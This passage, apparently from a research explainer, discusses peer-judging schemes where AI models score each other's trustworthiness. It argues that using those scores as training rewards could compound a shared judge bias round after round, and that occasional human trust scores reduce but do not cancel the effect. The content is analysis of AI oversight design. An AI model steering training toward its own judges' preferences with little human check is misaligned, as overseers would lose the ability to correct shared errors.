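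This would be a bigger problem in training than in evaluation. If the trust scores served as rewards, training would push models towards whatever the current group of judges prefers, and the updated models would then judge the next round. A mistake shared by the judges could grow with each round, even if the verdicts contained no cycles.

Human judgments can limit this effect. Chang and colleagues describe a version in which the walk sometimes picks the next model using a person's trust scores instead of the current judge's. In the example above, if this happens at one step in five and the person trusts both halves equally, the bloc's share falls from 83% to 74%. That is still above the 70% from a plain average over the models, so a small amount of human input would not fully cancel the amplification.
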